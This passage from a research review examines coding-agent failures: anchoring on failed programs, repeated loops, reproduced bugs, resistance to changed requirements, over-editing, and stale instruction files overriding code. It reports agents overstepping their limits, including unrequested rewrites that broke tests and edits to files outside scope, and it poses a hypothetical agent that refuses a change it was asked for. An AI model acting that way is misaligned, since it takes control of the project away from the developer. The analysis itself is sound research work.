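| The failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

Telling the models that they had failed made little difference, but they found far fewer solutions when shown the failed program. Prompt length alone can't explain this, because the models did as well with the longest prompts, which contained both the program and the test facts, as with the shortest.

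İşcan disagrees with Verma about test output. Models solved 15 more cases with facts from the tests than with generic advice, a significant gain, although a separate sample of 60 cases leaned slightly the other way. When the prompt contained test facts but no failed program, the models solved fewer cases than with nothing added, which is hard to explain by anchoring. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, small models have trouble with added material in general, and anchoring is only part of the problem. No form of feedback significantly beat blind resampling in either experiment.

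### Does the penalty fade in better models?

Verma repeated the experiment with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model and with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. Across all six configurations, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the success rate of first attempts rose (r = 0.96). Verma's explanation is that staying close to an earlier attempt does less harm when that attempt is nearly right.

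| Model | First attempt | Penalty (points) | Penalty as a share of retried tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

Part of this trend arises because a better model fails fewer tasks, so it makes fewer retries in which anchoring could do harm. The last column corrects for this by dividing the penalty by the share of tasks the model had to retry. After this correction, the four weaker configurations look much alike, and the evidence that the effect fades comes only from the two largest models. Verma also cautions against treating six unevenly spaced points as a law.

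A straight line through the six points puts the penalty at zero when the first-attempt success rate is about 85%. The strongest models of late 2026 may still be affected, because their success rate also depends on the task. With one reply per issue, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed fewer than half of the SWE-bench Verified issues in Adkins and Trapaidze's experiment. If the penalty depends on the quality of the first attempt, it could return on hard problems. Tests on single functions with complete test suites can't settle this, and both experiments have only one author each.

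### Guidance without the failed program

Feedback on a failed program can help a great deal if the prompt leaves out the program itself. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They collected 252 failed programs and allowed five retries for each. Resampling without feedback recovered 68.3% of the failures. Recovery rose to 85.3% when the prompt gave short instructions matched to the type of failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. It fell to 21.4% when the prompt gave the same kind of instructions but also showed the failed program and asked the model to edit it. Because that prompt added both the code and the request to edit it, the request may have contributed as much to the drop as the code did.

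The advice didn't have to match the failure. Recovery was 86.1% with advice chosen for a different type of failure, and the same with one fixed set of advice for each task. The model apparently lacked general facts about the task that the developers could have given it from the start. On another task, the robot had to grip a nut by its rim, and standard advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

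İşcan notes that most positive results for self-repair come from stronger models or from models trained to use feedback. Those experiments often supply the failed code, the test results and the request to repair together, so they don't show which part helped. Agents in real projects also need feedback to learn things that resampling wouldn't reveal, such as the format a payment provider accepts.

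### Repeated errors in long sessions

An agent's history can contain dozens of its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how such mistakes affect later steps. Models were given a dictionary that matched words to numbers, and at each turn they had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They still counted a later answer as correct if the model added correctly to the wrong total.

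The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors were added. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest either that these models' training rewards success more than continuing the text, or that the models work out each turn independently because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. Keeping a running sum is very different from writing software, so this result is a reason to expect less anchoring from reasoning models in coding, but not proof of it.

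Studies of actual coding agents mostly count loops:

- *Wink* (2026) examined hundreds of sessions that users of a coding tool had marked as disliked. Some agents made the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, or kept failing to fix syntax errors they had introduced.
- *SWE-Compass* (2025) sampled 600 failed runs from each of three models and made infinite loops one of its six types of failure. The type includes repeated attempts at the same solution, but also endless reading of files.
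- *SWE-EVO* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often got stuck in loops, while several other open models mostly failed by writing the wrong logic. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning does not reliably prevent loops.

The problem seems to have become rarer. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that cycles of failed edits account for under 4% of failures in newer models, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The two figures come from different tasks, and a language model classified the newer failures, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

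An agent that lacks a necessary fact may also repeat itself because it has no better idea, so a loop doesn't prove anchoring either. The copied-state test that Mohammadi and colleagues propose could help tell these two causes apart if the copy left out the failed attempts.

*SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a way to use failures as evidence without showing them to the agent. In one example, five runs on a Rust project had failed. The agents kept finding or editing an option called `rename_all_fields`, then went back to reading files without testing the edit. A separate program monitored new runs for this pattern and, when it appeared, had the agent propose eight possible next actions from its ordinary context, which contained nothing about the old failures. One proposal was to run the relevant tests, and the run that continued from it fixed the issue. Four of five new runs succeeded. This is a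 single example, and the extra proposals may have helped even without the information from the old failures.

### Bugs that were there before

Agents also encounter bugs that other people wrote. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave each model all the code before the buggy line and compared the line it wrote next with the buggy version and the later fix. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that were correct or closer to the fix and 149 that were buggy or closer to the bug. GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug in 27.84% of cases and the exact fix in 27.66%. According to the paper's abstract, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in its main table give 415 of 1,043, or 40%.

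This is weaker evidence of anchoring than the title suggests, because the buggy line was not in the prompt. A model that reproduced the bug exactly is more likely to have learned it from training data. GPT-4o's results on newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, support this. Its exact copies fell to 6.16% and its exact fixes to 11.16%, as one would expect if it had memorised both the buggy and fixed versions of the older projects. But the newer tasks differ in other ways too, and the much smaller Gemma-7B copied slightly more bugs on them than on the older ones.

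Some errors could come from either memorization or the surrounding code. In one example, the code should read a second path from an object called `p2`, but the original programmer wrote `p1`, and so did GPT-3.5. The model may have remembered the published bug, or it may have copied from a nearby line that reads the first path. The similarity scores are not enough to determine which happened. They also can't establish that a line close to the bug is wrong unless someone runs the code.

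Two older studies that İşcan summarises give more direct evidence that models copy from the context. Dinh and colleagues (2023) found that models solved fewer tasks when the code they were given contained a bug. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put a related but wrong function in the prompt and found that the models' answers became more like it, in ways that verbatim copying alone did not explain.

Inspecting a model's internals isn't yet a practical way to tell a correct line from a remembered error. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found internal signals that predicted errors fairly well. Steering the model with such signals corrected 4.04% of its errors but broke 14.66% of its correct programs.

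Suppose `cart.py` converts prices to cents with `int(price * 100)`, which truncates instead of rounding, and an agent asked to write a refund function truncates there too. To find out whether the agent copied the bug, the developer can correct `cart.py` and repeat the request several times in fresh sessions. If the bug disappears from the refund function, the agent was copying the old code. If it persists, it probably came from the agent's training.

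## Failure to carry out a requested change

Old code can also get in the way when a developer changes her mind. Suppose the shop's agent is halfway through converting prices to integer cents when she writes that she now wants Python's exact decimal type instead. The agent might:

- refuse, and argue that cents are the better choice;
- carry on converting prices to cents;
- switch to decimals but break the yen invoices, which worked before;
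- switch to decimals and also rewrite the tax calculation and rename a dozen functions.

Strictly speaking, the agent resists change only if it refuses or keeps using cents. In the other two cases the developer gets her decimals, but the agent also breaks something or does extra work she didn't ask for. A test suite alone won't distinguish these outcomes. The tests would fail both for an agent that ignored the request and for one that broke the yen invoices, and they may well pass for one that rewrote everything.

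### A change halfway through the work

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents on changes that arrive in the middle of a task. The agent first works normally for a set number of actions. The test program then saves the conversation and the files, and resumes from that point twice. Nothing changes in the Clean continuation, while the Shifted continuation introduces a change relevant to the task that the agent has to notice and deal with. Both continuations share the same earlier steps, so nothing the agent did before the change can explain a difference between them.

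The benchmark has 120 scenarios built on real tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two similar collections, with ten scenarios for each of 12 kinds of change. In some scenarios, a colleague edits the code the agent is about to fix. In others, the user revises the goal, a tool starts to require a different kind of call, or evidence goes out of date. Each scenario's change arrives at nine different points in the work, giving 1,080 pairs of continuations per agent.

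For one pair, let *C* be 1 if the Clean continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the same for the Shifted one. The pair counts as a joint success if both succeed:

*R* = *C* × *S*

The paired success rate is the weighted average of *R* over all pairs, plus credit for runs in which the agent correctly finished the task before the change could arrive. The conditional retention rate is the share of Clean successes that the agent also achieved after the change:

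retention = sum of *R* / sum of *C*

| Agent's model | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
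| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71% | 4.12% | 2.10% | 14.97% |

All 17 agents did worse after a change. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest retention rate but solved only a fifth of the unchanged tasks, so skill at the original task doesn't reliably come with robustness to change. For GPT-6 Astra, 30.20% of 67.35 is 20.34, which equals its paired success rate, so early finishes added nothing to that rate. For Claude Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives 16.13, and early finishes account for the remaining 0.75 points.

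Astra's Shifted rate is 4.45 points higher than its joint success rate. In those cases it succeeded with the change and failed without it, which suggests that chance affects any single run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control this randomness. Randomness can't explain Astra's low retention, though. If they had rerun the Clean continuation, at least 67% of the successes should have recurred on average, because an agent's successes cluster in the scenarios that are easy for it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 11%, so its 15% retention rate is hard to interpret.

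Success depended heavily on the kind of change. When a user added code in the place where the agent was working, Kimi-K3 reached a paired success rate of 63.5% and Fable 60.8%. When a tool or session changed, or when evidence went stale, all 17 agents scored zero.

The strongest agents also did worse when the change came late. Astra's paired success was 20 points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than at one of the first three, and Fable's was 15 points lower. This may be because an agent with more finished work has more to anchor on. But a later change also comes with a longer context and different work left to do, which could also explain the drop, and a few open models did slightly better with late changes.

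### Is the changed task simply harder?

A Shifted run has to pass more checks than a Clean one. Besides completing the task, the agent must look at the current state before its first edit, carry out any recovery steps in the right order, and look again after its last edit. The run fails if any check fails. Even with no resistance to change, an agent that has an independent 90% chance of passing each check will pass a set of three checks 73% of the time and a set of five 59% of the time.

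The drop therefore has two parts. Let *F* be the success rate of an agent that receives the changed task in a fresh session, under the same checks. Then

Clean − Shifted = (Clean − *F*) + (*F* − Shifted)

The first difference measures how much harder the changed task is, and the second measures the loss from changing course. For Astra, they add up to 42.56 points. Huang and colleagues did not measure *F*, so the size of each difference is unknown.

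The team's controls address part of the objection. Every scenario has at least one solution that works with the agent's own tools, so none of the changes makes the task impossible. The token limit isn't the main problem either. For five of the agents, the team raised the post-change limit from one million tokens to 16 million, and paired success still ended between 7% and 12%.

In the most informative control, the team first told these five agents that something had changed, then also gave them a fresh view of the current state, and finally also deleted the conversation from before the change. Deleting the old conversation brought the largest gain of the three steps in four of the five agents, and a gain of 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. This is consistent with the old conversation holding the agents back, although deleting it also shortened the context. Even with all three measures, paired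 success reached only 11 to 18%, so most of the failures have a cause other than the old conversation.

The paper's 24 documented cases, all run with GPT-5.6 Sol, give an idea of what those causes are. The agent passed the Clean version in 11 cases and both versions in four, which leaves seven in which the change may have cost it the success. In none of the seven did it plainly carry on with a withdrawn requirement:

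- In a Django task, a colleague added a function that decides when two database operations may cancel out. The agent used the function at first and later deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, but the colleague's work was gone.
- In a task on Fluentd, a log collector, the agent fixed a crash but let the program accept confirmations meant for a worker process that had since been replaced.
- In a scikit-learn task, a reviewer wanted one library listed directly after another. The agent did this correctly and failed because it also edited a test file outside the permitted scope.
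- In a task on the web framework Express, the agent's code behaved correctly, but it never corrected a setting that supplied evidence from the wrong session.

The agent came closest to ignoring a requested change in the Express case, but the user would still have received working code. What it did in the scikit-learn case would count as good practice in many projects.

The zeros can't simply be counted as harm from the change, because a pair can succeed only if the Clean run succeeds. An agent that always fails the Clean version scores zero whatever the change does. In the same records, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Clean version in all four documented cases with stale evidence or a changed tool. Four cases with one agent don't show that this happened everywhere.

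### One final request, several histories

A cleaner experiment would keep the final task the same and vary only how the user arrived at it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, did this with five tasks taken from real changes to Python projects. In one of them, a program looks up passwords and other secrets. If a required secret is missing, the program must raise an error, and if an optional one is missing, it must return a default value. The agent received these rules in one of five ways:

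- *Direct*: the user states the final rules once.
- *Duplicate*: the user states them and then repeats them.
- *Split*: the user gives some of the rules first and the rest later.
- *Override*: the user asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with the final rules.
- *Cancellation*: the user adds a temporary request and then withdraws it.

The code, tests and time limit were the same for every history, and two reviewers independently checked that each history led to the same final rules. So a harder task or a stricter test can't explain a difference between histories, though it might in SWE-Shift. The agent also saw the whole conversation before it wrote anything, so it had no half-finished work to protect or break.

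Seven models, each in two harnesses, attempted all the tasks three times. After Wu and colleagues excluded runs with technical faults, the average success rates were nearly the same.

| History | Success rate | Failures after a direct success (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.8% | n/a |
| Duplicate | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

The paper relies more on individual comparisons. In 100 cases, an agent succeeded with the direct request and also had a valid run for each of the four other histories. In 35 of those cases, it failed with at least one of the four. In the secrets example, one agent passed every test after the direct request but kept the old behaviour for missing required secrets after the override.

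However, the 35 cases together are weak evidence that the history matters. The four histories produced 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13%. If each run failed independently at that rate, at least one of four would fail 42% of the time, which is more than the 35% observed. Agents fail the direct request 21% of the time overall, so an agent could easily fail 13% of the time on a second run of it. To show that the history has an effect, the team would have to give the same agent the direct request four more times and compare the results with the 35 cases. Wu and colleagues concede that runs vary by chance and that their control conditions don't provide this baseline.

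The differences between histories are also evidence against resistance. The most failures came after plain repetition, even though it contains no old requirement to cling to, and the fewest came after the override. With only five tasks, the margins of error are wide, and the ranking of the histories changed between repeats. Still, these results don't suggest that a withdrawn requirement does much harm if the agent knows about the withdrawal before it starts. Some failures happened because the agent ran out of time. Wu and colleagues repeated 41 runs that had hit the 20-minute limit, giving them 40 minutes instead, and 26 of the 32 with a valid result succeeded.

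### When the agent has to live with its own code

SpecPath made the agents wait until the conversation was complete, which also excluded a likely source of resistance, the code an agent has already written for the old requirement. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept that code in place. Its 26 programming tasks have 227 rounds in total. In each round, the user adds a requirement, corrects one or contradicts an earlier one, and the agent continues in the same session with the same files. The tests in each round cover every requirement that still applies.

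Shen and colleagues gave each of 13 agents two scores. For the multi-round score, the agent builds on its own code for up to 15 rounds and gets credit for a round if any of four attempts reaches and passes it. For the single-round score, the agent starts each round from a correct reference solution to all earlier rounds and has one attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0 on its own code and 76.7 on the reference code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, 78.9, but only 44.0 on its own code.

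The scoring rule explains part of this gap. A failed round ends the attempt, and all later rounds count as zero, so even an occasional random error can make an agent lose many rounds. The reference code also lacks any bugs the agent would have introduced, so a better score on it doesn't prove that the agent was resisting changes to its own design.

In early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that only extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected something and 25.0% of those that contradicted an earlier requirement. Contradictory requests may just be harder to implement, but agents could often complete the rounds they had failed when they started from the reference code instead of their own. A single attempt from the reference code solved 73.5% of failed correction rounds and 67.1% of failed contradiction rounds, compared with 57.0% of all failed rounds. This is equally consistent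 with resistance to change and with an early design that made the later change difficult.

The team also labelled the failures and found that in 87 to 90% of them, the main problem was that the agent missed a current requirement. The paper also gives figures of 28.6% for outdated behaviour among mid-ranking agents and 18.2% for broken earlier work among the best agents in late rounds. These two figures can't be shares of the same total as the missed requirements, so it is unclear how common either problem was. None of the labels covers refusal, and SpecPath counts a run without any code changes as an ordinary failure, so neither benchmark can show how often agents refuse to make a change.

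*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models in Claude Code on 61 tasks from 34 repositories, in which the user adds requirements but never withdraws any. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then for connecting lines that follow when someone drags a shape. An agent can't keep following an outdated requirement in these tasks, but it can fail to add the new behaviour or can break the old.

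When a request contained information that the agent could not have known before, the agent implemented it in its first response in 77.3% of cases. The other 22.7% include every failure for lack of skill, so refusing the change or carrying on as before can explain only some of them. Earlier work was also damaged, with 11.4% of the previously working requirements that the team later retested no longer working.

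Corrections were less effective than new requests. When a stage failed its tests, the user reported the problem and the agent had two chances to fix it, but only 15.4% of these stages became fully correct. One reason may be that agents repeated their mistakes, as in the retry experiments, where models often resubmitted a failed program nearly word for word. However, stages that fail once are also harder than average. In 20.9% of the cases where the agent fixed the reported requirement, another requirement still failed.

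Feng and colleagues examined every failed run and found that inadequate testing was a common reason for failure. In 75.3% of these runs, the agent had not tried the program the way a user would, or had tested only a helper function or a stand-in. For example, an agent may write a new routine for merging data and test it successfully while the live service still calls the old one. To the developer, this looks the same as an agent sticking to the old behaviour, but the agent did write the change and never checked whether it took effect.

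Another result suggests that changing requests aren't harmful in themselves. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got the full list of requirements at the start, 51.6% when they got the same requirements one stage at a time, and 64.1% when they also got error reports. Stages give an agent more turns to work and a smaller job in each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the growing conversation, but these advantages outweighed any harm the conversation did.

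### When the agent changes too much

The opposite of resistance is over-editing, in which the agent fixes the problem but rewrites far more code than the fix requires. Tests rarely reveal this because the rewritten program can still work correctly. The developer has to read the extra changes, which may also break behaviour that the tests don't cover.

To measure over-editing, one has to know how small the correct change is. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions and put one or two small bugs into each, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting an index by one. Undoing the bugs is then a known minimal repair, and in half of the tasks it changes a single token.

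Let *B* be the function with the bug, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

*E* = *d*(*M*, *B*) − *d*(*G*, *B*)

In a 50-token function where `int` should be `round`, the known repair replaces one token, so its distance is 1/50, or 0.02. If a model makes the same repair but also adds 50 tokens of input checks, its distance is 51/100, or 0.51, and *E* is 0.49. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much harder the new code is to follow by counting added branches and nesting. They calculated both measures only for repairs that passed the tests.

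Developers' judgments broadly agreed with the distance measure. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Where they had a clear preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases. But a high excess is not always a fault. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, about one in six of those that could be judged were legitimate alternative fixes.

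The size of the edits varied widely. For a bug that needs a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests. Other models fixed the same bug with a median of two inserted lines. Of the repairs with the highest excess, 64% added broad input checks and fallbacks, and 63% solved the whole problem anew instead of correcting the faulty step. About a third changed what the function returned or its side effects, which could break other parts of a real program.

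Some of the more detailed results rest on little data. Bugs in slice bounds, the start and end points of a section of a list, appeared to lead to the largest edits, with an excess of 0.353, but only three of the 400 tasks contained one. Off-by-one errors in list indexing had an excess of 0.244 and occurred in 20 tasks.

The basic prompt asked the model to fix and complete the function. A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This clause lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of model and settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. Across these combinations, added complexity fell by 26.6% and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The clause helped most where the excess was largest. It nearly halved the excess of GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, from 0.299 to 0.159, and made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, which already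 made small edits.

Longer reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect. With the basic prompt, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared but made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the added clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller and simpler edits when they reasoned longer, while DeepSeek V3.2 made larger and more complex ones.

Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally fixed more bugs, but their edits did not become steadily smaller. With the basic prompt, the average excess in edit size rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest versions fixed so few bugs that their averages mean little.

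Since a single clause makes such a difference, over-editing seems to be largely a default when nobody tells models how much to change. Training can shift that default. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 − *E* for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. On kinds of bugs that were not in its training, the model fixed 78.2% with an average excess of 0.050. A model rewarded only for working repairs fixed 73.5% with an excess of 0.189. Training on examples of minimal repairs worked much less well, because the model learned to undo the bugs it had seen. It fixed 93.2% of familiar bugs and 45.8% of new ones.

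The experiment used short functions with a small, known fix, and the models had no repository to explore. The developer who wants decimals instead of cents needs edits in every file that handles prices. Telling the agent to keep as much of the original code as possible might lead it to leave some of those files unchanged, which would replace over-editing with resistance to change. The experiment didn't test this because it excluded requests that call for broad changes. For such requests, it seems safer to name what has to stay the same, such as the yen invoices, than to ask for as little change as possible.

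## When rules, comments and code disagree

A requirement that a developer wrote down long before the session can mislead an agent. Suppose the shop has finished its conversion and every module now stores prices in whole cents, but AGENTS.md still contains the line "Store prices as floats". The developer asks an agent to add gift vouchers without saying how to store their value. The agent has both the line and the code in its context but can't follow both.

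*D*, the count of missing facts that Mohammadi and colleagues propose, does not detect this conflict. The agent has seen that the shop uses cents, so *D* is zero, and the formula has no term for a second fact that contradicts the first. The team built a separate experiment for such conflicts.

### A written standard against working code

The researchers put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, next to modules whose code contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. The rules covered things like rounding money, naming functions and recording time zones. A script gave the agent a series of small programming jobs, each of which required a decision on all ten rules.

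The agents followed the document wherever it contradicted the code in all 39 trials, which covered three models in one harness and a second harness for comparison. They never edited the document or the code to remove the contradiction, and they didn't drift towards the code as the jobs went on. With 39 trials, the true rate of following the document could still be as low as 91%, but exceptions must be rare in this setting.

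An agent could follow such a document because it prescribes what a competent programmer would do anyway. To test this, the team ran some trials in which the document prescribed the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the document. For example, they divided money into floats and took timestamps from a clock without a time zone, although the existing modules did neither.

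To measure the harm from an outdated document, the team then kept the better practice in the code and varied only the document. They ran ten trials per version, which produced 3,385 decisions in total.

| Available to the agent | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| The code and a standard that agrees with it | 100% |
| The code alone | 33% |
| The code and an outdated standard | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an outdated standard rather than leave it in place. But deleting it is a poor substitute for correcting it, because agents without a standards document chose the better form only a third of the time.

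Agents used the better form only 33% of the time, even though every existing module showed it and no document contradicted it. The existing code had little influence on what they wrote, so the written rule in the 39 trials didn't have much to overcome.

### Print or logging

Xu and Wu tested how agents handle conflicts between existing code and the instruction files that harnesses load automatically. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In a typical case, the instruction file requires `print()` for warnings and status messages, while the existing modules use Python's logging library. The new feature works either way, but an operator who filters or redirects the log will miss the messages from `print()`.

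Each feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds, and the request never mentioned conventions. Every kind appeared in both directions, so in other projects the file prescribed logging while the code used `print()`. A general preference for logging therefore can't explain the results.

Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project four times. In two of the four runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. With this sentence, they told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. The experiment had 320 runs in total.

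| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code, while the rest matched neither. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

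Claude Code almost always noticed when the code conflicted with CLAUDE.md. In one final reply, it listed four modules that still used logging and other old conventions, and wrote that these "go against CLAUDE.md". It had concluded that the code was at fault. In the 79 runs where it named a conflict, 86.2% of its choices matched CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the old code to fit the file, though nobody had asked it to. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from existing files. In one, the agent replaced an enumeration called `Column` with string constants, so the project's tests could no longer import `Column`. Tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so an agent could fail even if it had updated the tests to match its new code.

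Lack of skill can't be the main cause, because the same agents, on the same projects, followed the code in nine out of ten choices once the user's file included a sentence instructing them to. That sentence also instructed them to point out inconsistencies, which may have led Codex CLI to compare the file with the code in the first place. Claude Code was already naming the conflicts, so the rule about precedence must account for most of the change in its choices.

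### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu base their explanation on the instruction hierarchy, in which the instruction file outranks the code because the code arrives as tool output. They add that instruction files often phrase descriptions of the code as commands. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, the line stays the same, so the outdated description still ranks as an instruction.

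The effect occurs even without the demand in Claude Code's preamble that the model follow the file exactly. Codex CLI adds no such demand, and it matched the file in 93.9% of choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code.

Evidence that coding agents apply such a ranking is limited. In a small pilot, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed conflicting rules in different parts of a coding agent's input. Across nine model versions, rules in system prompts, project files and user requests generally prevailed over rules in tool and skill descriptions. This fits the ranking, but the pilot didn't test how models rank the code they read, which reaches them through tool outputs rather than tool descriptions.

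The argument also has a gap, because the hierarchy ranks commands, and a line of code that calls the logging library is evidence of how the project works rather than a command. A model can learn to ignore commands in tool output without learning to disregard evidence there. The explanation works only if the training carries over from commands to evidence, which Xu and Wu don't test directly.

They do derive the predictions that agents will follow the outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence with the rank of an instruction will reverse the outcome. Both came true, but a simpler account predicts the same results. Agents may prefer an explicit statement to a pattern they have to infer from code, however the statement reaches them. The added sentence is just as explicit as the rule it overrides, so it should work under either account.

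STYLE.md provides a partial test. It was an ordinary file in the project folder, so its rules presumably reached the agents as tool output, just as the code did. A ranking by channel would therefore favour neither source, yet the agents followed the document over the code every time, which supports the simpler account. The comparison is imperfect because the job descriptions apparently told the agents to reread the document, which may have given it the authority of the request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading explains the result.

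A cleaner experiment would keep the code the same and place the rule in AGENTS.md in one condition and in a document the agent finds on its own in the other. If the ranking is what matters, the agent should follow the rule much less often in the second condition.

The ranking also doesn't explain why the rule's subject mattered. Both agents usually matched the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. In the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code matched it less than half the time, although these rules came through the same channel as the others. An agent that always stored money the same way, regardless of the file, would match it in about half of the projects. Claude Code may therefore have had a firm preference in these two areas, though the overall rate can't confirm this.

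### When following the file is correct

Following the file over the code is a mistake only if the file is out of date. Suppose instead that the shop's developers decided last week to switch from floats to cents, and wrote "Store money as integer cents" in AGENTS.md before changing any code. An agent that stores the gift vouchers in cents does what the team wants, while one that copies the existing floats gives the team another file to convert.

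From the rule and the code alone, the agent can't tell this shop from one whose developers switched from cents to floats and forgot to update the file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that developers use instruction files for conventions, architectural decisions and non-negotiable rules that they expect to hold in every session. When code breaks such a rule, the code is usually what needs to change. On that reading, Claude Code's remark about the modules that "go against CLAUDE.md" was reasonable.

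Xu and Wu study only outdated files, but a project whose code consistently contradicts a written rule could just as well belong to a team starting a migration. If their 40 projects had belonged to such teams, the success rate would have been 90.1%, and the added sentence would have reduced it to less than 10%. The experiment therefore shows which source the agents follow, but whether that is an error depends on what the team intends. If a developer adds the sentence to her own file, agents will probably follow the old code whenever her team writes down a new convention before adopting it.

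Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions, which helps in some cases. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" is a description that the agent can check against the code. "Store money as integer cents" could be a rule or a description.

The project's history could often settle the question. If the code changed after someone wrote the line, the line is probably outdated, and if the line is newer than the code, the team is probably moving towards it. Neither experiment tested whether agents can use such evidence. An agent that can't find any should at least tell the developer about the conflict. Codex CLI didn't, but Claude Code nearly always did, which makes its behaviour more useful than you would expect from its 7.5%.

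### Outdated lines from real projects

Outdated instruction files seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after their first commit, though an unchanged file can still be correct. An automatic checker found that instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories referred to code that no longer existed. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that someone had already deleted.

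Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines in the instruction files of active open-source projects. Each line gave a path to code or tests that the maintainers had since moved, and no later edit of the file had corrected it. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, to fix 22 bugs in these projects. Across runs, they left the outdated line as it was, corrected it or deleted it, and changed nothing else. The table counts the runs in which the agent used the old path.

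| Outdated line | Left in place | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of a source file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

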